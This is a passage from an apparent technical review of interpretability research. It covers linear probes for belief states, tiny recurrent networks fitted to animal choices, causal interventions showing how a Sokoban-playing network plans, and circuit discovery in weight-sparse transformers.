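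At each position in the sequence, a transformer builds up a list of numbers called the residual stream, rather than carrying a hidden vector from one step to the next. Every layer adds its output to this stream, and attention heads bring in information from earlier positions. The transformer that Shai and colleagues trained had four layers with one attention head each and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and it could read up to ten symbols at once. They recorded the last layer's residual stream for every possible input and fitted a linear probe to predict the three probabilities from the 64 numbers. The probe's outputs formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle.

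A regression from 64 numbers to three might produce a picture resembling the fractal by chance, so they ran several controls. The fractal was missing early in training and emerged gradually. A probe fitted on 20% of the data reproduced the pattern on the other 80% with similar error. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target fractal the same but broke its link to the sequences, and the probe then mapped every point to the middle of the triangle.

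In Mess3, different beliefs give different probabilities for the next symbol, so most of the fractal could appear near the output of a network that stores only what it needs to predict the next symbol. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. It has 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but not for later ones. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol predictions.

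For this process, the beliefs could be read from all the layers joined together, but not from any single layer. Joining them gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier. A linear probe can also miss a belief that the network represents nonlinearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves this same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

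Another rival explanation is that a network uses only the last few symbols. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests this by comparing the language model's predictions and representations with those of models that use only the last k symbols.

The transformers that Shai and colleagues studied predict symbols and don't act, so there is no action to trace. The researchers say they did not directly test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm by which attention could carry out a constrained version of the update.

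In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. If each agent has three memory states and one of them has three possible actions, a joint belief about both agents needs 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 numbers, while separate beliefs need 10. The transformer learned separate beliefs, and linear probes accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in each. Inserting a different belief about one agent also changed the predictions almost as it should, although this didn't work for every process they tried. Here too, the transformer only predicts what the agents will do.

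### Agents that remember more than the belief

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) studied networks that act, including in the tiger problem. They point out that decoding tests whether the belief can be computed from a network's memory, not whether the memory can be computed from the belief. A network that stored the complete list of growls would pass any decoding test, but its memory couldn't be reconstructed from the belief, because "left, right" and "right, left" lead to the same belief.

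They therefore use a test that Mikulik and colleagues introduced in 2020. They train one model to translate the network's states into beliefs and another to do the reverse. In each direction, they measure how far the translated states are from the true ones and how much reward is lost when the actions come from the translated states. If all four differences are small, the network and the belief calculation are equivalent for practical purposes.

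They compared two types of agent with the same layer sizes. The first learned from reward alone. In the second, the recurrent part learned to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate policy chose actions from a narrow layer that summarised the history. Both agents performed close to the optimum in the easier tiger problems, but both recurrent layers failed the belief-to-network test, so each network kept distinctions that the belief does not contain. The predictive agent's narrow layer came closest to the belief.

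Translating the states of untrained recurrent layers into beliefs worked well in a simple betting task, much as linear probes worked well on Hennig and colleagues' untrained networks. Translating beliefs into the layers' states failed.

The extra detail in memory doesn't change the action in the situations an agent was trained on, but it may matter in others. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a version in which the tiger can change doors and a growl is correct 70% of the time, then tested them with growls that are correct 80% of the time. The predictive agent's total averaged −15.9, close to the optimum, while the reward-only agent's averaged −25.6. The agents also differ in how they were trained, so memory may not account for the whole gap.

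### Networks small enough to plot

A probe can find only quantities that the evaluator has thought to label. The Pong machine that Danesh and colleagues examined branched on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Someone probing that network for the speed of the ball or the position of the paddle would have missed this. With a very small network, the evaluator can plot everything the memory does instead of guessing what to label.

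Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, fitted such networks to the choices of individual monkeys, rats, mice and people, using eight datasets from six reward-learning tasks. In the simplest task, a monkey chooses between two options. One is rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities swap without warning. The network receives the previous choice and its result, updates its units, and outputs the probability of each option. Training adjusts its weights to predict what the animal does next, whether or not the choice is a good one.

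Networks with one to four units predicted the animals' choices better than any of the more than 30 classical models tested. As a check, Ji-An and colleagues also fitted networks to choices simulated with known rules. The best network predicted these choices as well as the true rule did and needed the same number of memory variables.

A network with one unit has one number for a memory, which they express as the preference

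L = log [Pr(option 1) ÷ Pr(option 2)]

L is zero when the network is equally likely to choose either option and positive when it is more likely to choose option 1. After each trial, L changes by an amount ΔL that depends only on L and on that trial's choice and result. Two options and two results make four possible inputs, so the evaluator can plot the network's entire update rule as four curves of ΔL against L, one for each input.

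To trace a run, the evaluator starts at the current L, reads the change from the curve for the latest input, adds it, and repeats. Suppose the curve for a rewarded choice of option 1 were the straight line ΔL = 0.3(2 − L). If L starts at −2, where the probability of option 1 is 0.12, the first such reward adds 1.2 and the second adds 0.84, bringing L to 0.04 and the probability to 0.51. The slope of the line is the learning rate, since each reward closes 30% of the distance to 2. At L = 2, ΔL is zero, so further rewards leave L unchanged.

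The curves make it possible to compare rules at a glance. This table sets the network fitted to one monkey beside two classical models of the same animal. The model-free learner adjusts the value of an option after each result, and the Bayesian model updates a belief about which option is currently better:

| Feature of the plot | Model-free learner | Bayesian model | One-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
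| Effect of an unrewarded choice | moves L towards zero | same as a reward for the other option | moves L towards zero |
| Effect of a reward for a strongly disfavoured option | large | small | large |
| Values where L can settle | zero, and one on each side | one on each side | zero, and one on each side at unequal distances |

The monkey's choices therefore look more like model-free learning. But the network's curves are bent, which no classical model in the comparison predicted. A bend means the learning rate changes with the strength of the current preference, which Ji-An and colleagues call a state-dependent learning rate.

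For a network with two units, the plot is a map with arrows. One such map showed another unexpected rule. When an option goes unrewarded, its value drifts towards the value of the other option, not towards zero as most models assume. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to the classical learner, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with the usual drift and almost as well as the two-unit network.

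The pictures work only when the memory is small. The networks that best predicted people's choices in the more complex tasks had 5 to 20 units, so the researchers fitted linear equations to the changes instead. The method also needs a lot of data. A network fitted to one animal alone needed 500 to 3,000 trials to beat the classical models, although training it to imitate a larger network that had learned from many animals could reduce this to 350.

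These networks model another agent's behaviour. The four curves faithfully trace how the one-unit network makes its choices, but they are only known to match the monkey's choices, because its brain may produce them in some other way.

Ji-An and colleagues made the same kind of plot for a network trained to earn rewards itself. Its task had two stages, and the first choice usually led to one of two places that gave rewards at different rates. Earlier work had taken such an agent's behaviour as evidence that it planned with a model of the task, but this network's plot looked more like that of a Bayesian learner. The plot had several parallel lines for each input, rather than the single curve a one-number memory would give, so the same preference could change by different amounts depending on earlier inputs. Like the recurrent layers that Kuo and colleagues tested, the network's memory held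 traces of the history that an exact belief would have discarded.

### Information that does not reach the action

Even when a network's memory contains the belief, the action may not depend on it. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units could estimate future reward accurately, even though probes recovered much less of the 25-number belief from them than from larger networks. The larger networks therefore held information about the belief that this task did not require.

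Conversely, a memory can hold the belief in a form that is hard to act on. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of encoding a belief, using the same learning algorithm on eight tasks. An encoding that allowed accurate reconstruction of the belief was not necessarily a good input for choosing actions.

Being able to decode information about the future from an agent's memory does not establish that the agent plans. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that linear probes of a foraging agent's memory recover its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, and interprets this as support for long-range memory and planning. But if an agent moves in a regular way, its present position and direction already predict much of where it will be. The memory probe should therefore be compared with a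 probe that receives only those two quantities. Even if the memory probe is more accurate, that would not establish that the agent uses the future position to choose its moves.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, tried to measure the distance between what an agent represents and what it does. Their agent was gpt-oss-20b, a language model far too large to trace completely, in a 9×9 grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model received the whole grid at every step, so hidden information could not excuse a bad move. They probed its activations for its position, the key and the door, and estimated from its past moves how much it valued each state. The belief–action gap is then

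gap = (highest expected value of any action) − (expected value of the action taken)

with both expectations calculated from the decoded belief. A gap of zero means that the model took the best action according to its own estimated belief and values.

Before the model wrote any reasoning, probes identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy on held-out states, and placed it within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time. Yet the gap between its actions and the decoded belief averaged 0.47 over all steps. After reasoning, this gap fell to 0.27, although the probes had become less accurate.

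The size of the gap depends on the estimated values, which are not very reliable. The value model predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four moves would get about 25% right. Part of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model valued. Okcu and colleagues got more direct evidence by changing the model's inputs and activations. When they replaced the model's reasoning with text from another decision, its choice tended to follow the new text. Its choice changed much less when they edited activations from which probes could read the state accurately.

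## Testing whether an internal plan causes the action

A probe can detect information that the action doesn't depend on. To find out whether a memory state helps cause the action, an evaluator therefore has to change that state while the system runs and see whether the action changes too.

### Copying a state from one run into another

The simplest intervention uses two runs that lead to different actions:

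1. Run the system on input A and save the internal state at a chosen step.
2. Run it on input B and record its action at the same step.
3. Run B again, but overwrite its state at that step with the one from A. Leave everything else as it was in B, including the current observation.
4. Measure how far the action has moved from B's towards A's.

The last step works better when it measures a number rather than the action itself, because a network can come close to switching actions without actually switching. A common choice is the preference, the network's score for one action minus its score for the other.

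Here is an invented example. A robot passes an arrow and later reaches a junction that looks the same in every run. In run A the arrow pointed left, and the robot's preference for turning left is +3. In run B it pointed right, and the preference is −3. After the evaluator copies the memory vector from A into B, the preference in B becomes +2.4:

share carried = (2.4 − (−3)) ÷ (3 − (−3)) = 5.4 ÷ 6 = 0.90

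The copied state accounts for 90% of the difference, and the robot in run B now turns left. The other 10% must come from something the evaluator didn't copy, such as the memory of a second layer. The shares of several parts don't have to add up to 100%, because two parts can carry the same information.

The evaluator should also copy a state from a third run in which the arrow pointed right. The preference should then stay near −3. If it moves far from that value, the copying itself is disturbing the network.

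In a stricter test, the evaluator predicts the exact action in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) compares the output after each swap with the output that a simple model of the computation predicts. In the tiger problem, suppose the agent has heard one growl on the left in run A and one on the right in run B. The evaluator copies A's memory into B, and the next growl comes from the left. If the memory holds the net count, it should go from +1 to +2, and the agent should open the right-hand door. Without the swap, the count would be 0 and the agent would listen. The fraction of swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) measures in language models. *Emergent Symbol-like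 Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) applies similar causal interventions to small networks that must keep a count, although these networks predict sequences and don't act.

### A network that plays Sokoban

The most thorough tests of whether a network's internal plan causes its actions use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Each test level has four boxes and measures 10×10 squares, including the outer wall.

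In Sokoban, the network receives the whole board at every step. Its memory carries the partial results of a computation that takes longer than one step, rather than making up for missing information.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network called DRC(3,3), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has 1.29 million parameters and learned by trial and reward, without a model of the game. It consists of three parts:

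- An encoder turns the image of the board into features.
- Three recurrent layers, called ConvLSTMs, store 64 numbers each for every square. They update each square from the squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. All three layers run three times per move, and each of these rounds is called a tick.
- A final block with 256 hidden units turns the last layer's state into an action.

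The memory contains 10 × 10 × 64 × 3 = 19,200 numbers, far too many to plot as one could for a one-unit network. But it is laid out like the board, so an evaluator can look up what the network stores about a particular square.

### Editing the plan

Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions. They call a plan causally represented if a simple model can decode it from the network's state and if changing the state changes the actions as that model predicts.

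For the first condition, they trained linear probes on each square's numbers. One probe predicts whether a box will move off the square and in which direction. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was 86.4 out of 100 on hard levels. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

For the second condition, they used the probe to calculate an edit. If h is the list of numbers at a square and p the probe's weights for "up", the probe's score for "up" is p·h. The smallest change that raises this score to a chosen value α is

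h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) × p ÷ ‖p‖²

For an invented case with two numbers, let p = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), so the score is 10. To raise it to 30, the edit adds 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 times p, which gives h′ = (4.4, 4.2). Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero. They then checked whether the next action followed the edit, and did the same for three other probes:

| What the probe reads | Prediction (F1) | Action follows the edit (average) | Action follows the edit (best case) |
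|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but editing along the next-box probe hardly ever changed the action as intended. As a control, these weak results make it unlikely that the box edits worked merely by disturbing the network.

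The average of 49.3% includes edits that would have pushed a box somewhere it could not easily leave, such as against a wall, and the network tended not to follow those. The best-case figure of 82.5% is generous because it counts a test as a success if an edit towards any of the three other directions works without getting the box stuck. When the edits stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest this may be because they edited only one square, leaving contradictory information in the others.

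### Steering a whole route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network, also with three layers and three ticks. They trained probes for the agent's moves and the boxes' moves, and edited many squares over whole episodes.

They designed 25 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which a box can reach its target by either. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each kind. The network normally takes the short route. To change this, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its weights for the right direction to the square where the long route begins. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated it with random vectors of similar size:

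| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | With random vectors | Box takes the long route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often and their results varied widely, perhaps because almost any large disturbance can disrupt the short route. The box result in layer 3 is therefore the clearest evidence, because random vectors succeeded only 4.1% of the time there.

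Bush and colleagues could easily edit the agent's planned moves in these levels, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's action only 7.1% of the time. Bush and colleagues edited several squares in simple levels, where the agent was walking freely. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time in hard levels, where the agent is often pushing a box and its move then depends on the plan for the box. They report that they needed their more precise edit to see any causal effect in hard levels.

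### Moves that buy time

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They call this behaviour pacing and argue that it gives the network time to finish its plan.

The probe results support this. At the start of a cycle, the box probe's F1 score was 51, compared with 68 at the same point in episodes without a cycle, so the plan was less complete than usual. The score improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them.

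Changing the time available gives stronger evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues showed the network the first image several times before letting it move. Six of these "thinking steps" removed about 75% of the early cycles. When a cycle was about to begin, they replaced it with the same number of thinking steps, and in 60% of levels the network then followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps. They also retrained the network with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty. It then stood still more often, but the total number of steps it spent in cycles or standing still stayed about the same.

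Six thinking steps also raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. The repeated image contains no new information, so the gain can only come from more computation.

### Path channels

A probe's weights spread over many numbers at once. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read much of the plan from single channels. A channel is one of the numbers that a layer stores for every square, so anyone can view it as a picture of the board. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state by hand and edited some of the groups to make the agent take a different action:

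| Channel group | Number | What the channels hold | Action follows the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | squares from which a box will move in a given direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | the same for the agent | 53.2% |
| Combined path | 29 | plans for two or more directions | – |
| Grid next action | 4 | the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Pooled next action | 4 | the next action, at every square | 99.7% |
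| Entity | 8 | mainly the positions of targets | – |
| No label | 21 | unclear | – |

The pooled channels feed the block that picks the action, so their 99.7% result is expected. The result for the box-movement channels matters more because they can hold moves many steps away. Some hold moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, which lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

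Taufeeque and colleagues call the first three groups path channels. To test whether these channels serve as memory, they erased the channels' values from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current image. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they erased all 59 path channels, by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of them, and by 10.5% when they erased the 37 other channels instead.

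The plan grows through kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new value from the old values around it. Encoder kernels first put positive values next to boxes and targets. Extension kernels then lengthen the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Kernels for going straight have larger weights than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight.

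At walls and other obstacles, the path channels get negative values. The extension kernels spread these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another path. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values at a wall positive, and the network planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The edit prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values have other uses.

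Short-term channels for different directions help choose between paths by suppressing each other at the same square until only the strongest stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good paths, both channels stayed active.

They also planted two unfinished plans in the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. It therefore seems that the network usually prefers short routes because they normally connect first, not because it compares their lengths.

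Knowing the mechanism helped fix a failure in large levels, where the plan's values faded before its two ends met. The network could not solve simple zig-zag levels bigger than 15×15, but it could solve them up to 25×25 after the weights that update the hidden state were multiplied by 1.2.

### One push from image to action

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate the choice of a path on one level and the later stages on others. Together, these give the following trace for a box whose target lies below it and to the right:

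1. The encoder kernels put positive values in the box-down and box-right channels, next to the box and the target.
2. The extension kernels lengthen two paths, down then right and right then down, from both ends. Negative values keep them from running past the target.
3. At the box's square, "down" and "right" start out almost equal. "Down" reinforces itself slightly more strongly and has suppressed "right" by the last tick of the second step.
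4. An agent-down channel copies the planned push one square higher, where the agent has to stand to push the box down.
5. When the agent is on that square, the grid-next-action channel for "down" becomes active there. The agent's planned move down also suppresses the channels for the other directions.
6. Pooling spreads this value across the board in the pooled-next-action channel. The final block reads it, and the agent moves down and pushes the box.
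7. The next image shows the agent and the box in their new positions. The encoder kernels respond with the opposite sign and erase the completed move from the plan.

An evaluator can check each stage by editing it, but this trace is less exact than the five-row table for the tiger problem. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the kernels mostly through averages, and many individual kernels are shifted or include an extra square.

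They also could not explain how the network determines when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan prevails, for no reason they could find. The roles of the 21 unlabelled channels are also unexplained, although the ablation suggests these channels matter less than the path channels. The account mainly describes one trained network, but four others trained separately had similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same suppression between directions.

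Researchers also disagree about whether the network searches, that is, compares several plans by their expected value. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. In 2025 they argued that the path channels work somewhat like a value function, because targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. Bush and colleagues point to examples where the network seems to drop a bad plan for a better one.

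### Memory for computing and memory for unseen facts

If someone erased the Sokoban network's memory in the middle of a level, the network could start planning again from the next image. A T-Maze agent that had lost its cue could not recover it at the junction, even with extra computation. The Sokoban network can also use the visible board to correct a plan that an experimenter has edited, whereas the T-Maze agent sees nothing at the junction that it could use to correct an edited cue.

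Even when an agent sees only part of its environment, it may use its memory for something other than remembering what it saw. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained a recurrent network with 11,367 parameters to find a red ball in a 7×7 grid while seeing only the 5×5 area in front of it. The network succeeded on 95% of new maps. A version trained and tested with its memory erased at every step succeeded on 67%.

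The first network may have done better because it remembered parts of the map, but knowing the time also helped, since each episode ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time. Reveron-Fonseca gave the memoryless version the current step number as an extra input on ten training seeds, and its success rate rose by 24 points to 91.5%. A linear probe could also read the step from the first network's memory, with an R² of 0.84. He concludes that the memory served largely as a clock. It is still unclear whether the first network's remaining lead of a few points comes from remembering the map or from keeping better time.

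This experiment measures how well an agent can learn to perform without memory. To find out what a trained agent would do if the contents of its memory were changed, researchers would need an intervention like those in Sokoban.

### Interventions in partially observed tasks

*SAGE* (2025) reports a test like those in Sokoban, on a robot that sorts red and blue blocks. Both colours are always on the table, so the image doesn't determine which one to pick up. The researchers replaced the policy's inferred state with a 0 or a 1 while keeping the images the same, and the robot picked the colour that corresponded to the number. However, the policy was designed to take this state as a separate input, so the researchers did not have to locate it in a learned hidden vector.

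*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that fully trained recurrent policies settle into repeating cycles of hidden states as they act, and that similar behaviours tend to have cycles with similar shapes. This correlation doesn't establish that the hidden states cause the behaviour. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports that replacing beliefs inside a language model with nine billion parameters made its predictions follow the new beliefs, but that model was predicting symbols, not acting.

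Taufeeque and colleagues traced a plan in Sokoban through a network's channels and weights to the action. As of October 2026, no study appears to have done the same for a remembered fact in a partially observed task.

Swapping internal states can also miss a memory that lies outside the network. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes an agent that stored information in its surroundings. A robot could do this by keeping to the left-hand wall after seeing a left arrow, then turning towards the closer wall at the junction. Copying its memory vector into another run would change nothing, and the evaluator might conclude that the arrow didn't affect the turn. The evaluator has to move the robot to find this kind of memory.

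## Finding the circuit behind an output in small transformers

Taufeeque and colleagues could find much of the Sokoban network's plan by eye because each channel of its memory is a picture of the board. A transformer has no such pictures, so an evaluator has to find out which of its many parts contribute to an output before working out what those parts do. The output is usually a prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), which takes the place of an action.

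### The parts of a transformer

At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each number is a channel. In each layer, two kinds of component read from the stream and add their results to it. Feed-forward layers, made up of units called neurons, work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. A trace therefore has to include which positions the heads read from and what they copied. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

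### Circuits and pruning

Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry the output of one component to the input of a later one. A circuit is a subgraph. The size of the graph depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) divides GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, into 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 feed-forward layers, the input and the output. The graph has roughly 32,000 edges, partly because a head's query, key and value count as separate inputs.

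To find a circuit, researchers choose a behaviour, collect prompts that produce it, and choose a measure of how well the model performs. They then remove parts of the model's computational graph for as long as the model still performs well on that measure.

Researchers remove a part by replacing its activation with something uninformative, which is called ablation. They can use zero, but later layers may never have received a zero there in training. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over many texts, which keeps its usual level but removes whatever was specific to this prompt. Researchers can also copy in the activation from a prompt with one relevant detail changed, just as an evaluator can copy a robot's memory from one run into another.

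There are two ways to test the resulting circuit:

- **Sufficiency:** ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the model still does the task.
- **Necessity:** ablate only the circuit and check that the model now fails.

A circuit can be sufficient to produce an output without being necessary. If two attention heads do the same job, a circuit that includes only one of them may be sufficient, but the model will still produce the output when that circuit is removed.

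### Training a transformer with few connections

In an ordinary, dense transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so a neuron reads from every channel and a circuit can have a huge number of edges. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the share of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

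The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks that each require a choice between two next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In that task, the two versions of a prompt differ only in the opening mark, so the model has to use earlier text to choose the closing one.

For each task, they gave every node an on–off switch and trained the switches to keep both the loss and the number of nodes left on low. Switching a node off fixed it at its average activation. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the correct token.

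When the sparse models and dense models had the same loss on ordinary code, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. These smaller circuits were sufficient for the tasks, and ablating only them severely damaged performance.

### From an opening quotation mark to a closing one

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose ones that looked simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`, and the model has split it into the tokens `print`, `("` and `hello`. The trace then runs as follows:

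1. The token `("` enters the residual stream at its own position.
2. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron becomes positive because the token contains a quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's result as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the final token is always positive, so the head puts its weight on the position of `("`.
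4. The head copies the value from that position to the final one.
5. The value is positive, which favours a closing double quotation mark. A string that began with a single mark would have produced a negative value and the opposite choice.

The circuit stores the mark's position and type separately. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things in the training data, so these descriptions hold for this task but not necessarily for all code.

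Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and writes the result to one channel. If this average is above a threshold, a head in layer 4 causes the model to output two brackets.

A circuit that counts open brackets by averaging over tokens can make mistakes on long lists. Suppose the signal is 1 at every open bracket and 0 elsewhere. A nested list with two open brackets among ten tokens gives 0.2, a flat list with one gives 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens but still has two open brackets, its average falls to 0.1, and the circuit will treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then produced it in the whole, unpruned model by making the lists longer. They also made the model close a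 flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched open bracket in an earlier comment. Longer lists caused the same mistake in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for a circuit than a good score on the task used to find it.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the position of the token that defined it, either `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a later head uses it as both query and key, finds that position, and copies the type from there. Gao and colleagues are less sure of this account because the circuit does not separate as cleanly into parts that each have one meaning.

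### Circuits that pass the test and are still wrong

The 16-fold reduction depends on the pruning program, which can succeed at a task in ways the original model does not. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Predicting "he" after a man's name and "she" after a woman's took about 10 nodes. But when Drori pruned a model for a nonsense version of the task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, he found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning program must have assembled this circuit from parts that normally do other things.

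In one circuit for the sensible task, an attention head reads from the name in the original model but reads equally from every position after pruning. The circuit still works because the values it keeps are close to zero everywhere except at names. Tracing the pruned circuit would therefore not show how the original head finds the name.

Drori also pruned a model on sentences in which the final "him" or "her" refers to the first of two people. In every sentence used for pruning, one person was a man and the other a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. This shortcut would always fail when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, but many of the pruned circuits got almost all of them wrong.

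A commenter on Drori's post suggested that ablating many nodes at once lets the program choose errors that cancel out. The commenter proposed ablating random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the program can't rely on this cancellation.

Drori mostly replaced activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, and acknowledges that replacing them with averages might have given more faithful ones. He attributes the problem to pruning rather than to sparse training. Gao and colleagues also checked their interpretations by copying activations between prompts, so the evidence for the string-closing circuit does not depend on the pruning score alone. They agree that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

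### How many single weights have an explanation

Another way to avoid the problem is not to choose a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single nonzero weights across all the text a model might be given. They removed a weight and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions describing those places, such as "the token is `import` or `from`".

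To score a description, they switched the weight back on only where the description applied:

recovery = (L₁ − L_f) ÷ (L₁ − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss with the weight active only at the positions described. A description is good if switching the weight on only at those positions recovers at least 75% of its effect, and switching it on only at the other positions recovers at most 25%. The description may cover at most half of all positions, which rules out "everywhere". For the weight linked to `import` and `from`, the two figures were 100% and 0%.

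They sampled weights from the feed-forward layers of four models. The strictest test required a description to hold reliably across ten new samples of text:

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the description | Passes on new text | Passes the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
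| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many explained weights, but more than 90% of its nonzero weights still lack a reliable explanation. The abstract's range of 12 to 31% for sparse models is higher than the strictest test supports.

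These descriptions identify when a weight matters, but not what it computes. They rarely involve more than two or three neighbouring tokens, and none tracks a condition across a prompt, such as being inside an open string. The method can't express that kind of memory well, so a weight that helps maintain it would count as unexplained.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a given model size, making the weights sparser worsens predictions. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves predictions and makes circuits smaller, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. So an evaluator will usually have to trace an existing dense model.

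Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense one, with a pair of maps before every attention and feed-forward layer. One map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other converts them back. Training rewarded runs that switch from one model to the other partway through for matching the dense model's predictions.

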